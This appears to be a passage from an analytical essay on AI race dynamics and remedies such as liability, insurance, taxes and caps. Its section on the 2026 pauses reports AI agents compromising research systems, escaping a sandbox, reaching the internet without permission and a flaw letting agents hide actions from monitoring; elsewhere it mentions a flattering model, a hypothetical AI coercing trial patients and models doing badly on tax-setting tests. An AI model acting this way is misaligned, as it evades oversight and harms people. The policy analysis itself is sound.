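The 10 per cent group was added later, and its members did play unsafe more often. But the three groups played at different times and differed in nationality, and the gap is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

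The findings in the paper's title and abstract come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not preregistered. In the main exploratory analyses, a rival's unsafe move roughly doubled the odds of a player making one in the next round. The statistical model they had preregistered allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout. In that model, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance.

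The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in the lead more likely to play unsafe again.

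The rules of the game may account for some of this behaviour. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can play unsafe at no risk and earn more by doing so. A player with even the smallest lead also wins the whole prize. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe gets 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from splitting the 100-point prize. If he makes a single unsafe move, he wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points, but has a 10 per cent risk of losing them all, so he averages about 99. One unsafe move therefore raises his average score even in the group with the highest maximum risk, which may be why raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference.

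The experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that played alone. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limitations, and also that the risk was private.

The game is weak evidence about a shared catastrophe because its risk was private. A setback cost the winner a few pounds and cost nobody else anything. Real developers might be more careful than these volunteers, since their own lives could be at stake, or less careful, since most of the loss would fall on strangers. The volunteers also had nothing to fear from a careless rival except losing the prize, whereas developers who could die from a rival's mistake have a reason to restrain or help that rival.

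### Role-play and expert opinion

Role-playing games give participants more than two options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some of these decisions secret. At the end, a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

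The companies generally raced. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. Deception was common. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing, although Gan's model predicts that immediate publication would end such a race. They usually cooperated only when a government imposed it.

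These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and write the paper, and who had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Some of the racing comes from the game's rules, which make companies race ahead unless governments act. Still, many players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and in at least ten sessions most players worked in AI development or governance. Apparently, people who understand the danger will race anyway, at least in a game. The sessions are probably more useful for discovering how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often one would.

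*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the highest-rated risks. On average, the experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent, or 7 per cent if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions. Catastrophes included financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so the 16.6 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

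The survey also does not test whether competition makes developers careless. The definition the experts saw already included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their ratings measure how much harm they expect from racing. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and specialists may overrate the danger they study. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

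Some people also worked on more than one of these projects. Saeri organised the session in which the Intelligence Rising facilitators pooled their recollections, and Han co-authored both the experiment and the Delphi study. Agreement among the three projects is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Hurried releases

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, where it had once given them months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, but faster tests do not fully make up for less time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months of testing. Competition is a plausible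 explanation, especially as OpenAI changed its safety policy that same month so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model and that the release was experimental. The late documentation made outside scrutiny harder, but it does not prove that Google skipped any tests.

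Rivalry explains less about OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to trials in which users liked the update. A monopolist could have made the same mistake, though a company with rivals has more reason to care what users like.

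Cost can also explain a missing precaution. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had not been monitoring every training and testing run in which a model could use tools, concentrating instead on the runs it considered riskiest. In the summer of 2026 it extended its monitoring, which was estimated to need about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company with no competitors would also be tempted to avoid that expense, but rivalry adds to the temptation because the same computers could be used to develop the next model.

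### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026. The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

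*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

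The second pause began in September, after a model being tested got answers from an outside chatbot even though it was supposed to have no internet access, cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* reports. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

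Each pause followed an incident that was damaging to OpenAI itself. Its systems had proved insecure, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes pressure on AI companies from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. OpenAI announced the September pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a leading firm slows down alone if the danger to its own profits is great enough. The pauses are therefore good evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but much weaker evidence against the claim that developers would be more careful without competition.

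Rivalry may also have shortened the pauses, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how long it would have stopped without competitors. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed, more than three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had described new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

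Some of the new precautions have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its top models in what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages and expects to have to pause again, cash.ch reports. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, paused some of its own training that summer. In these cases, the developers raised their standards after something had gone wrong. A long pause that began before any incident would be better evidence that a developer can resist competitive pressure.

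### Charters, car exhausts and aircraft

Other industries have a longer record, and it does not show that competition always lowers standards. William Cary charged that Delaware won company charters by favouring managers. The law professor Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers cheat them, so states had a reason to compete by offering good law. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter. But Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that only smaller companies had this advantage, and that it had disappeared by the late 1990s.

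Even if Winter was right, his argument does not apply well to AI. Lax company law harms the same investors whose money companies seek, so those investors can protect themselves by refusing to buy shares. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe are not investors in AI companies, so they cannot protect themselves this way.

The findings on environmental standards are mixed too. The political scientist David Konisky reported in 2007 that American states adjusted their enforcement of pollution laws in response to the states they competed with for investment, though not only when those competitors became laxer, which is what a simple race to the bottom would predict. Standards have sometimes risen, as David Vogel described in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to give up. Other states could then adopt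 the same limits more easily, since the cars already existed. The equivalent for AI would be a large market that refused unsafe models, though a rule on sales would not cover a model that is dangerous during testing.

Besides facing the outside pressures that Askell and colleagues listed, a drug company usually cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved the evidence from trials, so skipping the trials would not get it to market sooner. Companies still race, but mostly to finish the same compulsory tests.

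Aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval, and flying has become very safe, but competition has harmed safety where oversight was weak. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had driven Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. It also criticised the American regulator for delegating too much of its oversight to Boeing employees. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

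Aircraft makers and their regulators have learned a great deal from crashes, each of which killed few people compared with the number who fly. The break-in at Hugging Face gave AI developers a similar chance to learn, and OpenAI tightened its precautions afterwards. Learning from accidents offers much less protection if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

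## Liability and compulsory insurance

A company has more reason to prevent accidents if it has to pay for them. Tort law, which lets people sue over harms other than breach of contract, can make it pay. A driver who must compensate anyone she hits has a reason to slow down, even though the pedestrians could not bargain with her beforehand. In Coase's example, this is the rule that makes the cattle-raiser pay for the crops his cattle trample.

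The law professor Gabriel Weil has done the most to apply this idea to AI catastrophe. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he said that liability works best when the harm is concentrated. Liability also means the government doesn't have to know which precautions make an AI system safe, because the companies have to work that out themselves.

### Negligence and strict liability

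Most accident cases depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution the defendant could have taken to prevent the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil expects this to be extremely difficult in AI cases, partly because American courts do not treat refraining from building the system as a reasonable precaution.

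In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, England, through badly maintained drains. Nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost, according to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017).

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create a large risk however careful people are. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks courts could add the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems to the list, or state legislatures could tell them to.

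Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would require, but releasing its model still carries a 1 per cent chance of a $2 billion accident. The release would earn it $10 million (these numbers are invented). The developer would release the model under negligence, because it would owe nothing after an accident, but would wait under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $20 million in damages.

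### When the company cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed defendants who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A company worth $800 billion that does $5 trillion of damage can pay at most 16 per cent of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Strict liability can suffer more from this problem than negligence does. Suppose the company's model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, and a precaution costing $600 million would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, far more than it costs. But under strict liability it cuts the company's own expected bill only from $800 million to $400 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution then saves the company the full $800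 million, so the company takes it. But this works only if courts know which precaution to require, and for advanced AI even the leading developers are unsure.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one occurs. They would be strictly liable for smaller accidents. If an accident showed that the same system might have done far greater harm, the court would add punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation.

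Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the company could not have been confident beforehand that a system willing to do this would do nothing worse. Weil would set the punitive damages in each case at

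*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect payment. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensation the company should have expected to owe in payable cases. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uncollectable risk, and *E*ₐ is the average of that measure over all payable injuries.

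Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The company could not pay $9 trillion of the disaster's cost, so *N* is 0.01 per cent of $9 trillion, or $900 million. If *C*ₜ covers only the accident, it is 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million. There is one kind of accident, so the last fraction is 1. The punitive damages are $900 million times 100, or $90 billion, which is 900 times the harm caused by the accident.

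The award is this large because the company pays it only in the one case in a hundred when the accident happens. On average, the company pays $900 million in punitive damages, $1 million in compensation for the accident, and $100 million towards the disaster itself. These add up to the $1.001 billion of harm it is expected to cause.

Weil explains *C*ₜ inconsistently, though. He defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. That harm is $100 million in this case, which would reduce the award to $900 million and the company's expected payment to $9 million. The scheme deters properly only if *C*ₜ is expected harm.

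Under that definition, making accidents rarer reduces a company's expected punitive damages only if the disaster also becomes less likely. If the company halves the chance of an accident, the award doubles to $180 billion and the expected payment stays at $900 million. But a company that prevents the accidents altogether pays no punitive damages, even if the disaster is as likely as before. If the chance of an accident is below about 0.09 per cent, the award exceeds $1 trillion and the company is judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well if companies expected few small accidents before a large one. He wants the formula to give heavy weight to the link between the two, but the last fraction only compares one kind of accident with another, so if there is only one kind, the fraction equals 1 however weakly those accidents are linked to the disaster.

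A jury would also have to estimate the 0.01 per cent chance of disaster. Weil would have it rely on experts and on tests of what the model can do, and judge the risk as a reasonable person would have before the release. He points out that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and thinks their errors would matter little as long as they were not consistently too high or too low. In a commentary republished by LawAI, he adds that other ways of governing AI face the same difficulty. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but the errors could still be very large. An estimate ten times too low would make the award $9 billion, and one ten times too high would make it $900 billion. Errors also stop cancelling out once some awards exceed what the company owns, because it cannot pay the excess.

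### What American courts would allow

American courts are unlikely to award $90 billion in punitive damages for a $100 million accident under present law. Such damages require malice or recklessness, so a merely careless company does not owe them. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits their size. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the Supreme Court rejected an award 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be acceptable. Nine times $100 million is $900 million, or 1 per cent of what Weil's formula requires.

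The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant might have caused. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because of that potential harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and in Weil's cases nearly all the potential victims are other people.

Weil believes state courts have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but he considers legislation more likely. A statute could also let companies know what to expect before the first accident, which courts cannot do. It could not override the constitutional limit, though a published formula might ease the Court's concern that defendants get fair notice of a penalty.

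Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability deals directly with the externality. He may be right about ordinary accidents, but for the largest disasters his case depends on awards far larger than American courts now permit.

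### Insuring dangerous research

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had earlier proposed using insurance instead of very large damages awards. Its proposal concerned experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The American government suspended funding for such work and commissioned a study, which quantified the risk of accidents but not the benefits of the research.

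Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, argued that funders need only estimate a project's expected damage, add it to the price of the grant, and let scientists decide whether the research is worth the total. For example, a $1 million project with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage would be priced at $11 million. The laboratory could pay the extra amount to a public body in advance, or the law could make the laboratory strictly liable and require it to buy insurance. Many universities cover accidents from their own funds, which would be far too small for a pandemic.

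Weil wants a similar requirement for AI, in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Liability alone does not deter executives who consider a disaster impossible, because they do not expect to pay damages. An insurer that disagreed would still charge them for the risk. This matters a great deal if, as the 2013 race model implies, developers who underestimate the danger are the most likely to win.

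An insurer also has a reason to monitor its customers. It might ask for the results of tests for dangerous abilities, inspect a developer's computer security and check how much of its models' activity the developer monitors. OpenAI left some training and testing runs unmonitored until the summer of 2026, and an insurer could have charged the company more for this.

Insurance can also have bad effects. A laboratory may hide a near miss if reporting it would raise its premium, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. A company with full cover may become careless, so they would have companies pay the first part of any loss themselves.

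### Why insurers stay away

According to Weil, liability policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, although he assumed in his paper that companies could insure up to $1 trillion. A $10 billion policy would cover 0.2 per cent of a $5 trillion disaster and a ninth of the punitive damages in the example above.

Insurers normally cope with large losses by covering many independent risks. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $100 million fire. It expects ten fires a year, costing $1 billion in total, and there will be more than twenty fires in fewer than one year in 500. With $2 billion a year it can almost always pay. Suppose instead that a single cause burns down every factory one year in a hundred. The average loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer needs $100 billion in the year of the fires.

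AI may resemble the second case, because thousands of businesses can run copies of the same model, all with the same flaws. Insurers would also have to work out how to estimate a risk with almost no history, for a market with few customers.

Insurers faced much the same difficulties with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of American reactors to buy as much insurance as the market would sell and limited their liability beyond that. Later amendments required the operators to share more than $10 billion of further costs if an accident cost more than one operator's insurance covered. Farquhar and colleagues note that capping companies' losses can encourage them to take too much risk. The operators also do not have to set aside their contributions in advance, so one accident could strain the whole industry. Farquhar and colleagues suggest raising the money beforehand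 through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their investment if a specified disaster occurs.

A liability limit the size of the nuclear industry's would make AI companies less careful. An $800 billion company would owe about $10 billion for a $5 trillion disaster, though it could pay 80 times as much. Farquhar and colleagues accept a limit only if it is high enough to keep companies cautious.

An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier AI companies, under which the others would help pay if one company could not cover all the harm it caused. Five companies worth $800 billion each could then pay up to 80 per cent of $5 trillion in damages, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. But a disaster caused by AI would probably destroy much of the value of all five.

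### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts request evidence from AI companies and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025). In February 2025 the Commission said it expected no agreement among member states, and it formally withdrew the proposal in October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, though the proposal was already in trouble.

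Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

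The EU has strengthened a different law, the Product Liability Directive. The revised version treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume both the defect and its link to the harm. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall outside it, because the victim was a company and the agents were taking part in a test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law that also covers testing and development. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

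In the United States, most claims over AI accidents fall under state tort law, and legislators have proposed bills to expand or limit liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers who publish certain information from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for some injuries that AI systems cause to people who aren't using them.

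An earlier version of California's SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over any model that an approved private organisation had certified. The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit would presumably help most in negligence cases, because it is evidence of care, which is not a defence to strict liability.

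### Causation, foreign developers and lost benefits

Even under strict liability, a victim has to show which system caused the harm. Weil expects this to be easier for AI than for greenhouse gases, because many harms will be traceable to a particular system and its makers. If one company trained a model, another adapted it and a third sold it, many American states let the victim collect full damages from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

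Deliberate misuse is harder to trace. If terrorists build a weapon with information that several models could have supplied, the victims may never learn which one did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention market-share liability, which divides the damages among companies according to their sales. This would compensate the victims, but a careful company would pay for its rivals' carelessness, so it would have less to gain from its own precautions.

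Foreign developers may own nothing that a local court can seize. Europe's product directive partly solves this by also making importers liable, but it does not cover developers that sell nothing in Europe. Strict rules at home could also drive dangerous work abroad. Farquhar and colleagues thought that many researchers would stay at the best laboratories anyway, and that leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing risky work. AI companies do not depend on journals, so large customers or suppliers of computing power would have to require it instead.

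Liability also does not remove the rivalry between developers. In Gan's model, developers that took into account all the hazard they added to one another's businesses still raced, and the risk was far greater than under a common rule. Paying for outsiders' losses as well should lower that risk, but only to the extent that courts or insurers could make developers pay.

Finally, full liability could prevent releases that would do more good than harm. In the earlier example with spillovers, a company that had to pay the whole expected cost of $100 billion would cancel a release that earned it only $10 billion, and society would lose $400 billion on average. For risky biology research, Farquhar and colleagues suggest increasing public funding to offset the new cost. A government could likewise pay AI companies for benefits they cannot charge for, while still holding them liable for harm. Limiting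 their liability would be worse, because it would save the most money for companies whose models could do the most damage.

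## Taxes, subsidies and caps

A court can make a company pay only after an accident, when the company may no longer have the money. A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. A Pigouvian tax on a training run or a release would equal the probability of catastrophe added by that run or release, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause. No company could pay for a $100 trillion disaster, but a large one could pay a $100 million tax on a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. An insurance premium works similarly, but an insurer sets the price.

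### From $100 million to $100 billion

The size of the tax depends on a probability that nobody knows. The table assumes a loss of $100 trillion and, as in the earlier example, a release that would earn the company an extra $10 billion.

| Added probability of catastrophe | Tax | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | Releases |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | Releases |
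| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | Only breaks even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | Cancels |

Strictly, the tax should cover only the part of the loss that the company ignores. A company worth $1 trillion already takes into account its own $1 trillion of the $100 trillion loss, so the last figure should be $99 billion.

The lowest tax would hardly affect a frontier developer's plans, and the highest would stop almost any release, so a legislator who chooses a rate from this range is in effect deciding whether releases happen. A rate from the middle of the table is not a safe compromise. If she thinks the top and bottom probabilities are equally likely to be right, and the company knows no more than she does, she should set the tax at the average of the lowest and highest, or about $50 billion. If she thinks the top probability is 10 per cent likely to be right and the bottom one 90 per cent,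 the weighted average is still about $10 billion, a hundred times the lowest tax. Nearly all of the tax comes from the higher estimate, so lobbyists would attack that estimate.

### What to tax

Faivre and Cen (2026) say in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax meant to change behaviour needs a base that officials can verify, that tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. Catastrophic risk has no such base. They list it among AI's possible externalities but call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative".

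Computing power, or compute, is the easiest thing to measure. But a developer could respond to a compute tax by training more efficiently, which would lower its bill without making the model less dangerous. It could also cut safety research, which uses the same chips. Large companies could avoid a tax on rented compute alone by building their own data centres. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the cost would spread to every product that uses a model, including drugs and weather forecasts. Corrective taxes often work by raising prices, as Faivre and Cen note, but no one wants to discourage weather forecasting. A reply to *Data Taxation*, an online proposal to slow AI by taxing training data, points out that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than those that follow, so the same training run would deserve a lower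 tax a year later.

A tax on deployment is no better. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger TheZvi warns that a fixed charge for each call to a model would encourage companies to train the most powerful model possible, so that each call was worth the charge. Taxing a percentage of revenue instead would avoid this, but neither tax would apply to a model still being tested, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

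A tax on capability, as measured by tests, would track the danger more closely. However, a company learns its model's scores only after training, when it has already taken any risk that training involves. It would also have a reason to make the model do badly on the tests used to set the tax.

A tax on estimated risk would fit Pigou's rule best, because a company that halved its risk would halve its tax. But the company would look for lenient assessors, and it would have little reason to search for dangers that might raise its tax. A workable compromise might be to tax compute and give credits for precautions that inspectors can verify. Faivre and Cen suggest credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks.

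### When a cap works better

A government could also limit a dangerous activity directly. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with caps when companies know more about their own costs than the regulator does. With a tax, the regulator sets the cost of each additional unit without knowing how many units a company will use, whereas with a cap it sets the number of units without knowing how much the limit will cost the company.

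Suppose the first unit of compute is worth either $10 billion or $14 billion to a company, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth $1 billion less. Only the company knows which. (These numbers are invented.) If every unit does $6 billion of expected harm, a tax of $6 billion a unit leads the company to use four units in the first case and eight in the second, which is best for society in both cases. A cap of six units is too loose in the first case and too strict in the second, and it costs society $2 billion on average.

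Now suppose the first six units are harmless and each one after that does $100 billion of expected harm. Under the same tax, the company still uses four units in the first case and eight in the second. Stopping at four gives up $10 billion of benefits from harmless units, and going to eight does $200 billion of expected harm. A tax of $8 billion per unit would keep the company to six units or fewer, but in the first case it would use only two, giving up $24 billion of benefits without preventing any harm. A cap of six units gives the best result in both cases.

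If the gain from another unit falls steadily and the harm rises steadily, Weitzman's result is that a tax beats a cap on average by

σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

Here *c* is how fast the gain per unit falls, *b* is how fast the harm per unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the gain, which measures the regulator's uncertainty. In the example with constant harm, *b* is 0, *c* is 1 and σ² is 4, so the tax is better by $2 billion. When *b* is larger than *c*, the formula is negative and the cap is better.

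Catastrophic risk may rise steeply once a model can, for example, escape its developer's control, which favours a cap, but nobody knows where that point is. This uncertainty makes the expected harm rise more gradually, though in this example a cap is still better than a tax. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve units, the expected harm from each additional unit rises by about $8 billion with each unit, still much faster than the gain falls. However, the cap should now be only about 1.3 units. A tax that jumped to $100 billion a unit at a known threshold would work as well as a cap, but only because it would effectively be one.

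### When cheaper compute makes a race less safe

Governments can also lower the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are proportional to

*X*ₛ^α / *X*ₚ^(θβ),

where *X*ₛ is its compute for safety and *X*ₚ its compute for performance. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

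If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at nine to one, a 90 per cent chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, doubling raises that chance to about 91 per cent. If θ is 1.5, doubling lowers it to about 88 per cent, because the more powerful system is harder to make safe and the extra safety work does not fully make up for that.

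Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical developers, cheaper compute makes the race less safe if θ is greater than α/β and safer if it is smaller. A compute tax could therefore backfire, since developers would cut safety work as well as performance. Nobody knows the value of θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that as chatbots get larger, their harmlessness improves about as fast as their helpfulness, but this is weak evidence about controlling much more capable systems.

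Subsidising a single developer can also help or hurt. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can't compete and the developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. Even helping the more careful developer can be a mistake, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. When one developer fears a disaster more than the other, it is often better in the model to subsidise the less fearful one, because competition reduces its precautions more. These findings come from computing the outcome for many sets of parameter values, not from a proof, and they are a weak basis for giving money to a careless company.

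A developer could accept a subsidy meant only for safety research and move its own compute from safety to performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheap compute in return for a promised level of safety. They also report a 2021 finding by Han and colleagues that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can lead to too much regulation.

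### Taxing adoption while the risk is unclear

A government may learn more about the danger by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors already using the technology cannot give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the rest later.

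In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one does, the average wait is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the remaining chance falls to about 8 per cent. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more powerful technology would do more damage, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

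The yearly tax that gives a sector the right incentive is

μλη(δ − γ)*Q*/(ρ − *g*).

Here μ is the chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage is δ*Q* to society and γ*Q* to the firm, where *Q* is the technology's quality. The technology's growth rate is *g*, and the discount rate is ρ. The tax again follows Pigou's rule, multiplying a probability by the loss the firm ignores. Suppose the damage is four times the sector's output, the firm bears half of it, η is 0.5 and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The tax then starts at 71 per cent of the sector's output with the slower growth rate, and at 500 per cent with the faster one, which amounts to a ban.

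A single tax rate for every sector may not be enough, because the firms that would suffer the least damage themselves adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. If hospitals had more to lose than the platforms, a uniform tax high enough to delay adoption by the platforms would delay hospitals even longer. The solution is either a separate rate for each sector or a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses. They prove that some temporary ban improves on no regulation, and find that combining it with a uniform tax is better still.

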